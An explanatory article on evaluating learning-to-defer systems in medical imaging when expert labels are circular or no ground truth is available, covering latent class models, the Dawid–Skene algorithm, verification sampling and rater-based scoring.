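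2. Combine all the experts' labels with the classifier's predictions, using a 2022 method called CROWDLAB. This gives a consensus label and a confidence score for each image. Discard images with a score of 0.5 or lower.
3. Treat the remaining consensus labels as the truth, and train the system to choose how many experts to consult.

LECOMH always includes the classifier's answer in the final decision. Its successor LECODU, described in *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), can also leave the decision entirely to one or more people. Both systems pick the people at random. CL2DC, described in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), instead chooses a particular expert, who either decides alone or has their answer combined with the classifier's.

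All three systems assume that the consensus is right often enough to stand in for the truth, which is reasonable when the experts' errors are mostly independent. But the experts and the classifier all contribute to the consensus label, so comparing them with it inflates their scores, and a mistake they all make will usually produce a wrong label with high confidence. Discarding uncertain images also removes some of the cases on which the experts disagree most, where a hospital would especially like to know whom to ask.

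LECODU did worse when trained on a majority vote or a random expert's label instead of CROWDLAB's consensus label, especially when about half of the simulated experts' labels were wrong.

CL2DC requires the classifier to handle a minimum share of cases alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that people generally do better than the classifier, so without this rule the system would most likely never let the classifier decide alone. Their experts may be better, but we would also expect experts to score better if they had written the labels, whatever their true accuracy. Even with perfect labels, adding an expert's answer to the classifier's can't hurt if the system isn't penalized for using the expert's time, because it can learn to ignore that answer. The system's tendency to consult people is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy.

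The best evidence for this approach comes from everyday photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained LECOMH on labels from one set of crowdworkers and tested it with another set, whose answers they scored against the photographs' original labels. The classifier alone was right 97.4% of the time and a single crowdworker 95.1%. LECOMH reached 98.8% while leaving half of the photographs to the classifier. Neither set of crowdworkers had written the test labels, so this gain can't come from scoring crowdworkers against labels they helped create.

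The test of LECOMH on colon tissue is much weaker. Three pathologists had labelled each image in the Chaoyang dataset, and the test label was the majority vote of the same three. LECOMH scored 99.58%, the same as a majority vote of the pathologists. The test can't show whether either method would agree with a better diagnosis.

The same dataset appears in the CL2DC experiments, where the three pathologists have accuracies of 88%, 91% and 99%. Zhang and colleagues credit CL2DC with finding the best one. If a majority vote set the labels there too, each two-to-one split counts as an error for exactly one pathologist, so the three error rates add up to the share of images with a split, which is 22%. The counts in the LECOMH paper give 21%. The third pathologist agreed with the majority in nearly all of these splits. That could be because this pathologist is the best of the three, or because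 they saw the other two answers and settled the disagreements.

### A label drawn from the chosen expert

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, included a similar dependence in a statistical model. They were trying to solve two practical problems with standard training methods, which require every expert to label every training case and can overload the best expert. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient after reading 162 cases in one day, when the average was 50.

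Their model describes how each training record arises:

1. An image arrives.
2. Each expert gives an answer, and so does the classifier.
3. The system picks one of them, with probabilities that depend on the image.
4. The label is drawn from the chosen one's answer.

Training uses the label to estimate who was chosen. Suppose two radiologists and a classifier are equally likely to be chosen before the label is seen, and a label matches the chosen radiologist's answer 95% of the time. The label is "fluid". The first radiologist said "fluid", the second said "no fluid", and the classifier gave "fluid" a probability of 0.7. The updated probabilities are in the ratio 0.95 to 0.05 to 0.70, which gives 56% for the first radiologist, 3% for the second and 41% for the classifier. The deferral rule then learns to choose the first radiologist more often for images like this one.

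Treating each label as the chosen expert's answer is a convenient fiction when the labels come from an outside source, as Nguyen and colleagues assume in calling them ground truth. In a closed pipeline, it is accurate because the chosen expert does supply the label. The model has no separate quantity for the true state, so it can't represent an expert who wrote the label and was wrong. If the first radiologist wrote all the labels, the best fit to the data gives that radiologist all the weight.

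Missing answers add to the problem. When a radiologist hasn't read an image, the method estimates what they would have said, using the label as evidence. Suppose a radiologist's other readings suggest a 60% chance of answering "fluid", the label is "fluid", and the system assigns equal probability to the label having come from this radiologist or from someone else. The estimate then rises to about 87%, so the radiologist gets credit for probably agreeing with a label on an image they never saw.

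The method also lets a hospital set minimum and maximum shares of cases for each expert. These limits were meant to prevent overwork, but in a closed pipeline the maximum also restricts how many cases go to a radiologist who appears infallible because they wrote the labels. The maximum doesn't help the system choose which cases to send, though.

### Who wrote the test labels?

A training method can work around poor labels and still get a misleading score if the same experts wrote the test labels. For comparison, in medical image segmentation, an expert outlines an organ or a lesion, and the reference is a mask that marks which pixels belong to it. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that selects either the model's outline or an expert's for each pixel.

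The researchers tested the deferral system on three collections of existing outlines by clinicians. The reference outlines came from STAPLE, a method that merges several people's outlines and gives more weight to those it estimates to be reliable. For the CURVAS scans, the reference combined outlines from the same three clinicians who served as experts. For Chaksu, a set of eye photographs, it came from a pool of clinicians that included the experts. For QUBIQ, the researchers used the first three clinicians as experts and made the reference from the others' outlines.

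The table gives the results with one expert as Jaccard scores. A Jaccard score is the area two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 100.

| Images | Expert helped make the reference | Expert | Model | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney (CURVAS) | Yes | 99.5 | 83.4 | 90.0 |
| Liver (CURVAS) | Yes | 99.4 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Eye (Chaksu) | Yes | 94.9 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
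| Brain growth (QUBIQ) | No | 86.1 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| Prostate (QUBIQ) | No | 77.8 | 91.6 | 94.6 |

The experts score higher on all three tasks where they helped make the reference. Including their labels in the reference would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show that it did, because the tasks also differ in the organ, the type of scan and the people who drew the outlines. A kidney may have a clearer edge on a CT scan than a growing region of brain has on an MRI scan, in which case any two clinicians would draw nearly the same line around the kidney. The QUBIQ collections are also small, with 39 brain images and 55 prostate images. The paper doesn't make clear whether the expert and model scores cover whole images or only some of the pixels, which makes them harder to compare with the system's scores.

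A better test would use only the CURVAS scans. The researchers could rebuild the reference from two clinicians' outlines and rescore the third clinician against it. Because the kidneys would be the same, any drop in the third clinician's score would come from the change of reference, although this would include the effect of having one fewer outline in the reference.

If the expert scores cover whole images, deferring every pixel to the expert would have scored 99.5 on kidneys against this reference. The system scored 90.0 and deferred only 3.2% of pixels. Tian and colleagues had added a penalty for deferral to the loss to stop the system from settling on this trivial solution. The prostate result is more encouraging, because the system beat the model by 3 points with help from an expert who had no part in the reference.

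Other tests, including the CheXpert experiments, simulate the experts from the labels and so treat every label as correct. The CL2DC experiments used Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort telescope images of galaxies by shape. The researchers made two experts by adding errors to the dataset's labels, so that each expert was better on some categories than others. Keswani's experiment also simulated its moderators from the labels.

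| Test data | Whose answers are scored | Where the test label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Real crowdworkers | Labels published years earlier |
| Chaoyang tissue images, as used for LECOMH | Three real pathologists | A majority vote of the same three |
| Galaxy Zoo images | Simulated experts, made by adding errors to the label | The dataset's own label |
| Offensive Twitter posts | Simulated moderators, made by adding errors to the label | The dataset's own label |
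| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Simulated experts who match the label after noise has changed it | The noisy label |

Only the first of these five scores real people against labels they did not help create. It is also the easiest task, since almost anyone can tell a cat from a lorry.

Reported expert accuracy can differ between papers that use the same dataset. Nguyen and colleagues used a single expert from the NIH chest X-ray dataset, with 99% accuracy on airspace opacity. The CL2DC paper lists three experts for the same finding and dataset, with accuracies of 80%, 89% and 94%. A researcher comparing the two papers would need to know how the experts and labels were chosen in each.

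### When deferred cases become training data

A hospital that starts with good labels can still end up with a closed pipeline if it adds radiologists' readings of deferred X-rays to the training data as labels.

Suppose the hospital begins with 1,000 X-rays that have an independent reference. The radiologist is right on 800 and the model on 850, with independent errors, so the model is correctly ahead. As a precaution, the hospital still sends some X-rays of the same kind to the radiologist and stores the answers as labels. The radiologist matches all the new labels, and the model matches 71%. After 173 new labels, the radiologist moves ahead in the combined records. After 1,000, the radiologist's combined score is 90% and the model's is 78%.

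If deferring to the radiologist has no penalty, a system retrained on these records will defer all such X-rays. Every new record will then have the radiologist's own label, so the radiologist's false lead over the system will keep growing, and retraining can't reverse it.

When the classifier decides a case without deferring, its own answer can become the label. This happens in Keswani's pipeline, which uses the system's final answer as the label even when the classifier alone produced it. The classifier then matches the label automatically, and training rewards the system for having chosen it. If the hospital stores no labels for these cases, the new training data contain only deferred X-rays and can't be used to measure how often the classifier was wrong on the rest.

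Retraining also teaches the model to predict the radiologist's readings, including the mistaken ones, so the system defers less often. Keswani and colleagues want the classifier to take over more of the work as it improves, which is a reasonable aim for a company with too few people. But the hospital would see the same fall in deferrals whether the model was getting better at detecting fluid or at copying one radiologist's habits.

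This can also harm new staff. A radiologist who joins later and notices fluid that everyone else missed will lose points for it and receive fewer of the cases where they could help most.

The hospital can easily prevent some of this by recording who wrote each label, leaving out a radiologist's own labels when it scores that radiologist, and never using the model's answers as labels for the model. It can also send a random sample of X-rays, both kept and deferred, to a second radiologist who doesn't see the earlier answers.

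If the second radiologist is also right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, the first radiologist would score 68% against these new labels and the model 71%. The order is right again, but the gap is only three percentage points. The hospital would need about 1,300 X-rays, each with answers from the model and both radiologists, for the gap to reach twice its standard error. With a perfect independent reference, about 460 would be enough. If the two radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, the first could still score higher than the model, even with 1,300 X-rays.

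## Estimating accuracy when the truth is never observed

A hospital can learn something about its radiologists' accuracy from how often they agree, even if nobody ever finds out which patients had fluid around the lung. Accurate radiologists agree often because a yes-or-no question has only one right answer, while radiologists who guess by tossing a coin agree half the time.

In the simplest case, there are three readers whose mistakes are independent, and each is as accurate on patients with fluid as on patients without it. If two of them have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement formula rearranges to

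2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose radiologists A and B agree on 74% of X-rays, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1, where a is A's accuracy. So 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

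The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. These readers would agree with each other exactly as often as readers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the hospital has to assume that its readers do better than chance.

The calculation also assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know the true state, knowing one judge's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Among patients who have fluid, B must be no more likely to miss it when A misses it than when A reports it. A and B can still agree often across all patients, because both tend to report fluid when it is there. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true state is an unobserved class.

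### Counting knowns and unknowns

Most readers have different rates of missing fluid and of reporting it when it is absent, so each reader has two unknown error rates. The share of patients with fluid is also unknown, which makes 2R + 1 unknowns for R readers. Their yes-or-no answers can form 2^R patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply 2^R − 1 independent numbers.

| Judges and populations | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
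|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |

With only one radiologist and one model, many combinations of error rates fit the records equally well. Adding a third judge provides just enough information to estimate the error rates. A fourth gives six more frequencies than unknowns, which can be used to check whether the statistical model fits. Walter and Irwig (1988) show in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that three judges are also the minimum when there are more than two possible answers. With four diagnoses, for example, two judges provide 15 frequencies for estimating 27 unknowns, while three provide 63 for estimating 39.

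The last row of the table comes from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). They apply the same two tests to two groups of people with different disease rates. Each group supplies three frequencies. If each test's error rates are the same in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its own disease rate.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. These estimates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests missed among 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture. This comparison doesn't check the estimated rates of false alarms.

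A hospital could apply the same method to a radiologist and a model, using patients from its emergency department and outpatient clinic. But emergency patients might have larger effusions, which are easier to see. If the error rates differed between the two places, there would be ten unknowns and still only six frequencies to estimate them from.

In 1998, Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the method to criminal trials, treating the judge and the jury as the two tests and burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, reports their estimates for 411 trials in which both judge and jury had given a verdict. Juries acquitted an estimated 19.2% of guilty defendants, and judges would have acquitted an estimated 1.2%. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent defendants was zero, with a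 standard error of 40 percentage points.

The judge and jury also hear the same witnesses. If a convincing liar persuades both, the method will count their agreement as evidence that they were right. Spencer adds that the correct verdict could be the one that matches what the defendant did or the one that matches what the evidence proved, and the verdicts alone don't show which of these the estimates describe.

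### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three or more judges, the usual way to estimate the unknowns is the method that Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. One of their examples was five anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. If we knew the true states, we could count each judge's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable true states. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

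1. Guess the true state of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each judge's error rates and the share of positive cases.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Recalculate the error rates, counting a case with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a positive case and 0.3 of a negative one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

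Suppose three radiologists read 100 X-rays, with + for fluid and − for no fluid:

| A, B, C | X-rays | Chance of fluid after one round |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 26 | 99.8% |
| + + − | 8 | 96.6% |
| + − + | 4 | 84.9% |
| − + + | 2 | 55.8% |
| + − − | 3 | 26.0% |
| − + − | 6 | 7.3% |
| − − + | 12 | 1.5% |
| − − − | 39 | 0.1% |

By majority vote, the 40 X-rays in the first four rows show fluid. Of these, A reported fluid on 38, B on 36 and C on 32, so their estimated sensitivities are 95%, 90% and 80%. On the other 60, A, B and C correctly reported no fluid 57, 54 and 48 times respectively, so their estimated specificities are also 95%, 90% and 80%.

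On two X-rays, A saw no fluid but B and C did. If there is fluid, the chance of these three answers is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036. If there isn't, it is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019. Since 40% of X-rays have fluid and 60% don't, the weighted chances are 0.0144 and 0.0114. The chance of fluid on each of these two X-rays is therefore 0.0144 / 0.0258, or 56%, whereas under the vote both counted as certain to have fluid.

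The next round reduces this to 46%, because A's estimated sensitivity rises while B's and C's fall. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and here it takes many more rounds to converge. The final estimates of sensitivity are 99% for A, 88% for B and 77% for C, and the estimated chance of fluid on these two X-rays is only 9%, so the result follows the best reader rather than the majority. The estimates would be less extreme if even one or two of the X-rays had received different answers, so the hospital can't rely on estimates from only 100 cases.

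Walter and Irwig fitted this kind of model to a larger set of readings, in which three radiologists had looked for thickening of the lung's lining on chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. By the model's estimate, the readers missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. Measured against their own majority vote, they missed only 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. In this analysis, using the majority vote as the reference raised each reader's apparent sensitivity by nine to eleven percentage points.

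The second reader seems to be the worst of the three, but Walter and Irwig point out that he may have applied different criteria, or the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other.

### Two worlds with the same labels

In the blind-spot example, every expert gives the same answer on a tenth of cases, and the model disagrees with them on 85% of that tenth. So far we have assumed that the experts are wrong there, but we now assume that they are right.

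| | Experts wrong on the tenth | Experts right on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy on the tenth | 0 | 1 |
| Model's accuracy on the tenth | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Expert's accuracy on other cases | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Model's accuracy on other cases | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expert's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Model's overall accuracy | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best rule if asking costs 0.05 | Never defer | Defer only the tenth |
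| System's accuracy with that rule | 0.85 | 0.865 |
| System's accuracy with the other world's rule | 0.765 | 0.78 |

The disputed tenth of 1,000 X-rays is 100 images. The experts agree with one another on all 100, while the model agrees with them on 15 and gives the opposite answer on 85. The two worlds differ only in the true state of those 100 patients, so the images and recorded answers are the same in both.

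A method that uses only these records must therefore choose the same deferral rule in both worlds, and that rule is wrong in one of them. The wrong rule lowers accuracy by 8.5 points in either world.

A latent class model still gives a single estimate because it assumes conditional independence. Any two of the experts agree on 82.2% of cases, so the formula for three equally accurate readers puts each expert's accuracy at 90.1%. The model being evaluated agrees with each expert on 71% of cases, which gives it an estimated accuracy of 76.2%. These estimates are close to the truth if the experts are right on the disputed tenth of cases. If the experts are wrong on those cases, the estimates are ten points too high for them and nine points too low for the model being evaluated.

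### What happens when judges share mistakes

Researchers have found such errors when they could check the estimates. Spencer describes a comparison from Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007). In it, 666 people took three tests for hearing loss, and a more reliable test showed who had it.

| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, checked | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, checked |
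|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The latent class model had underestimated all six error rates, some by more than half. Pepe and Janes derived the formulas behind such estimates for three tests and showed that the formulas use only the associations between the test results. They concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

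Another of Spencer's examples is a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau. It asked in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The model estimated that two of the questions missed only about 2% and 1% of those who had. University records showed that the actual figures were 26% and 25%. Someone who has forgotten a D, or would rather not mention it, will probably leave it out however the question is phrased.

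Spencer explains the pattern with a 1988 result by Uebersax. A latent class model sorts cases into the two groups that best account for the answers, so graduates who got a bad grade but consistently deny it are grouped with those who never got one. If the judges do no worse than chance, and the truth predicts their answers no better than the group does, their error rates measured against the groups can't exceed their real error rates.

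In 1985, Vacek found the same problem in Hui and Walter's method. As Walter and Irwig summarise the result, positively correlated errors generally make the estimated error rates too low, while the estimated disease rate can be too high or too low.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, used 504,000 simulated data sets to test whether data can show which judges, in this case diagnostic tests, make the same mistakes. Each data set had four tests, and the first two tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed the tests made errors independently typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two by about nine percentage points. With 5,000 patients per data set, the 95% intervals for their sensitivities contained the true value only about 5% of the time, because the additional data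 narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

A common check compares the observed rate of agreement between each pair of tests with the rate the fitted model predicts. It flagged the dependent pair in 12.1% of data sets and the independent pair in 64.9%. The fitted model matched the strong agreement between the dependent tests by assigning them higher accuracy, and then it mispredicted how often the independent tests agreed. The check worked properly in some simulations where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones.

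### Adding dependence to the model

Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but each term is another unknown to estimate, and with three judges the observed frequencies are only enough to estimate the unknowns already in the model. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that the standard methods need at least four tests when these terms are included. It uses prior information about the tests to make up for having fewer.

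Even with more tests, the hospital has to know what form the dependence takes. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that different assumptions about dependence give different error rates, but that the data can almost never show which assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that later simulations confirmed this, and that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

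Adding terms for the dependence between tests helps considerably if researchers already know which tests depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that including the correct pairs improved substantially on assuming independence. When they included every possible pair and used a method that shrinks the unimportant terms, the model often failed to converge if the dependence was complex.

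The bias isn't always large. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated a trait, such as disease severity, that affects the results of two tests. Ignoring this trait generally caused little bias, even when its effect was moderate. A hospital whose radiologists occasionally struggle with the same blurred images might therefore get usable estimates, but the dependence is much stronger when every expert makes the same mistake.

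### Is it still better than a vote?

A defender of latent class models could reply that the hospital has to combine its experts' answers somehow, and that a plain vote ignores differences in skill. Suppose one radiologist is right 95% of the time and two trainees are right 60% of the time, all with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 81.6% of the time. With enough cases, the Dawid–Skene algorithm would identify the radiologist as the best reader and follow the radiologist's answers, which are right 95% of the time. In the study by Huh and colleagues, the latent class labels were also slightly more accurate than the majority vote.

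But suppose the two trainees learned from the same person and always give the same answer, which matches the radiologist's in 59% of cases. The method for three readers then estimates that the trainees are right 100% of the time and the radiologist 59%. A majority vote would also follow the trainees, but it wouldn't produce a false estimate that they are always right. A deferral system that used the three-reader estimates would send its hardest cases to a trainee.

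The defence is therefore sound when the judges differ in skill and make mostly separate mistakes, but it gives the hospital no reason to trust the estimates when several judges had the same teacher.

### Estimating label noise from agreement

Machine-learning researchers have used the same idea to measure how noisy training labels are. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an annotator will record each possible label, given the true one, then uses the estimates to adjust a classifier's training.

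Their method starts with a table M of how often two annotators give each pair of labels. If T here stands for the table of error probabilities and D for the known frequency of each true label, then M = TDT. For a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, solving this for an annotator's accuracy gives

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Bucarelli and colleagues estimate annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. For example, if annotators agree 82% of the time, the estimate is that each is right 90% of the time. The method needs only two annotators because it assumes that everyone has the same error rates and that mistaking a cat for a lynx is as likely as the reverse. It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, and that labels people confuse with each other are equally common.

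These are reasonable simplifications for cleaning up a large dataset with many interchangeable annotators. But a hospital couldn't use the method to compare two radiologists, because it assumes they are equally good. The method would also estimate the blind-spot experts' accuracy at 90% when they might be right only 80% of the time.

### Checking a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to find out the true state for some of the cases. When the expert and the model agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference in their accuracies comes entirely from the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of all cases, and the expert is right on a share w of those, then

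h − m = d(2w − 1).

The hospital can calculate d from its records and estimate w by checking a random sample of the disagreements.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 X-rays from the scenario where the experts are wrong on the tenth. The expert and the model disagree on 2,900 of them, so d is 0.29. The hospital looks up or orders CT scans for a random 200 of these patients and finds that the expert was right on 83 of them, so w is 0.415. The estimated gap is 0.29 × (0.83 − 1) = −0.049, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to −0.01. The model is more accurate, although the expert scored 12 points higher when both were judged against the panel's labels.

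To estimate the two accuracies separately, the hospital also has to check some of the agreements. If both were right about 192 of another 200 patients, drawn at random from the 7,100 on whom they agreed, the estimates are

h = 0.71 × 0.96 + 0.29 × 0.415 = 0.802

m = 0.71 × 0.96 + 0.29 × 0.585 = 0.851.

The estimate weights each group of cases by its size in the full records, so checking a larger share of the disagreements doesn't bias it. If the hospital only wants to know who is better, it can check only the disagreements. It would then need scans for about 130 patients, instead of 460 drawn from all its X-rays, for the gap in accuracy to reach twice its standard error.

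A deferral system needs this comparison for each kind of case. The hospital can't tell from the labels who is wrong about the disputed tenth, but it can tell which cases to check, because the experts always agree with one another there and the model usually disagrees with them. If the hospital checked 20 of those disagreements and found the expert wrong every time, it could be 95% confident that the expert was right in fewer than 14% of them, which is enough to leave these cases to the model.

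The sample must be random to avoid verification bias, and the check must use an independent reference such as a CT scan, not another reading of the same X-ray.

Verified cases can also make a latent class model more robust. The National Institutes of Health summary describes a follow-up in which Albert and Dodd combined the model with a small percentage of cases whose true state they knew. The estimated error rates then varied very little with their assumptions about dependence.

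### Known error rates and different evidence

A hospital that can't check its own patients may know from earlier research how often its reference is wrong. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed how to correct a disease rate in this way in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

true rate = (labelled rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a panel catches 80% of effusions, reports an effusion in 5% of patients without one, and labels 12.5% of X-rays as showing an effusion. The true rate of effusions is then (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%.

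The panel's error rates can also correct the model's score. If the model reports fluid on 18% of X-rays and both report it on 7.65%, the model appears to catch only 61% of effusions. If its errors are independent of the panel's, its true sensitivity is

(0.0765 − 0.05 × 0.18) / (0.10 × 0.75) = 90%.

This correction can fail badly when errors are shared. Still, knowing the expert's accuracy would distinguish the two worlds in the example, since the expert is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. That figure would have to come from similar patients, because a radiologist who is right 90% of the time in one hospital may be less accurate in another where the cases are harder.

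The hospital could instead add a judge that uses different evidence. Hui and Walter thought conditional independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Suppose the hospital adds an ultrasound reading that is right 85% of the time, including on the disputed tenth, with errors independent of everyone else's. It would agree with the experts on 15% of the disputed cases if they were wrong and 85% if they were right. But the hospital has to know beforehand that ultrasound works on these patients. If the experts are wrong, the model is an equally good independent judge, but nobody can tell this from its answers.

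Different kinds of test can still miss the same patients. Okkaoglu and colleagues describe a set of tests for childhood tuberculosis in which culture, a genetic test and microscopy are all more likely to detect the disease when a child carries more bacteria. A very small amount of fluid can also be hard to see by any method.

### A range instead of a single answer

Without outside evidence, the hospital can calculate which conclusions hold under every assumption it considers plausible. From the records alone, it can conclude only that the expert's and the model's accuracies differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. In the running example, the expert could be anywhere from 29 percentage points less accurate than the model to 29 points more accurate.

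An assumption about shared errors narrows this. Let q be the share of the disputed tenth on which the experts are wrong, and suppose the model disagrees with them equally often whether they are right or wrong. If the accuracies on all other cases are unchanged, the expert's overall lead in accuracy over the model is 0.12 − 0.17q. On the disputed tenth alone, the lead is 0.85 − 1.7q, so with a penalty of 0.05, asking the expert is worthwhile as long as q is below 0.47.

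A hospital confident that q is at most 0.3 can therefore defer these cases. The expert's lead on them is at least 34 points, and the overall lead is between about 7 and 12 points. If the hospital is confident only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8, the lead on the disputed cases could range from 51 points in the expert's favour to 51 points in the model's, and the hospital needs to check some patients before choosing a rule.

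The range has to allow for errors in both directions. Alkhattab and Bokhary extended their dental calculation with a number, λ, for how fully the model shares its readers' blind spots. In their example, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the true sensitivity from about 26% to 24%. But λ covers only a model that finds fewer of the lesions its readers missed than the original calculation assumed. They warn that the model might instead find many of those lesions, so the true sensitivity could be above 26%.

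## Scoring against people when no truth is available

A hospital that can't verify its patients' true diagnoses can still measure whether its model or its radiologist agrees more with other radiologists. Agreement is different from accuracy, but for some tasks it is what matters, and researchers have developed several ways to compare it fairly.

### Leaving the expert out of the panel

The simplest precaution is to leave an expert's vote out of the panel that scores them. This removes the advantage of being scored partly against their own vote, but the comparison with the model is still unequal if the model is scored against the full panel.

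Suppose three radiologists make independent mistakes and each is right 80% of the time, as is the model. Each radiologist faces the other two. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the labels are right 80% of the time and the radiologist scores 0.68. The model faces all three, whose majority is right 89.6% of the time, and scores 0.738. It appears almost six points better than radiologists who are exactly as accurate, because it had better labels. (With four radiologists the problem happens to vanish, since a majority of four with coin-toss ties is no more accurate than a majority of three.)

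The hospital can correct this by scoring the model and each radiologist against the same panel. It removes one radiologist from the panel, scores that radiologist and the model against the remaining two, repeats this for the other radiologists and averages the results. The radiologists and the model then all score 0.68. Labels from two radiologists are noisier than labels from three, so the hospital needs more cases to detect a real difference.

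### One rater at a time

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) also insist on a common panel but object to the majority vote. They recommend scoring a classifier against each rater separately and then averaging the scores.

Their argument starts from the value of a correct answer. Suppose a forum must decide whether to remove a comment that a share s of its members find offensive. Removing it pleases those members and displeases the rest, so removal is worth s and leaving it up is worth 1 − s. A randomly chosen member agrees with removal with probability s, so one member's label gives an unbiased estimate of the decision's value. Averaging over several members makes the estimate more precise.

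A majority vote distorts this value. If 60% of members find every comment offensive, a classifier that flags everything has a value of 0.6. But it matches the majority of three randomly chosen members 64.8% of the time, and almost always matches the majority of a very large panel.

The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose all members find 100 comments offensive, and 30% of them find another 200 offensive. One classifier flags every comment and another flags none.

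| Scored against | Matches if it flags everything | Matches if it flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One random member | 160 | 140 |
| Majority of three | 143 | 157 |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100 | 200 |

Flagging everything satisfies more members on average, but it scores lower than flagging nothing under either majority vote. The vote gives almost no weight to the 30% who object to the 200 comments. Resnick and colleagues prove their result with a similar pair of classifiers. Neither classifier would be useful as a moderator, but the same reversal could occur between a model that is better on clear comments and a moderator who is better on divisive ones.

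Resnick and colleagues also recommend the one-rater rule for questions of fact where obvious mistakes do more harm than subtle ones. For example, a hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have.

This extension is much less convincing. If only one radiologist in ten would notice a tumour, a model scores 0.1 for flagging it and 0.9 for missing it, so the rule rewards the model for missing subtle tumours rather than just giving them less weight. Those scores might fairly reflect the hospital's legal risk, but the patient is just as ill however few radiologists would notice the tumour.

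Resnick and colleagues want classifiers scored against the truth when the question is factual and every mistake does equal harm. They prove that no finite panel of raters is guaranteed to produce the same score as the truth would. Scoring against a single rater can even rank two classifiers correctly when scoring against the majority vote of three raters ranks them wrongly. They consider it uncommon for the truth to be unavailable, because facts usually come to light eventually. But a fact that a scan would reveal stays unknown if nobody orders the scan.

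### How many raters is a model worth?

A score of 80% against human raters is hard to interpret without knowing how people would have done. Resnick and colleagues therefore propose a measure called rater equivalence, the number of raters whose combined judgement does as well as the classifier. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set aside one rater's label for each item.
2. Combine the labels of k other raters into a prediction of that label.
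3. Score this prediction and the classifier's against the label set aside, and average over many ways of dividing up the raters.
4. Find the smallest k at which the raters match the classifier.

Rater equivalence can fall between whole numbers. A value of 1.96 means the classifier does as well as asking two people about 96% of the items and one person about the rest.

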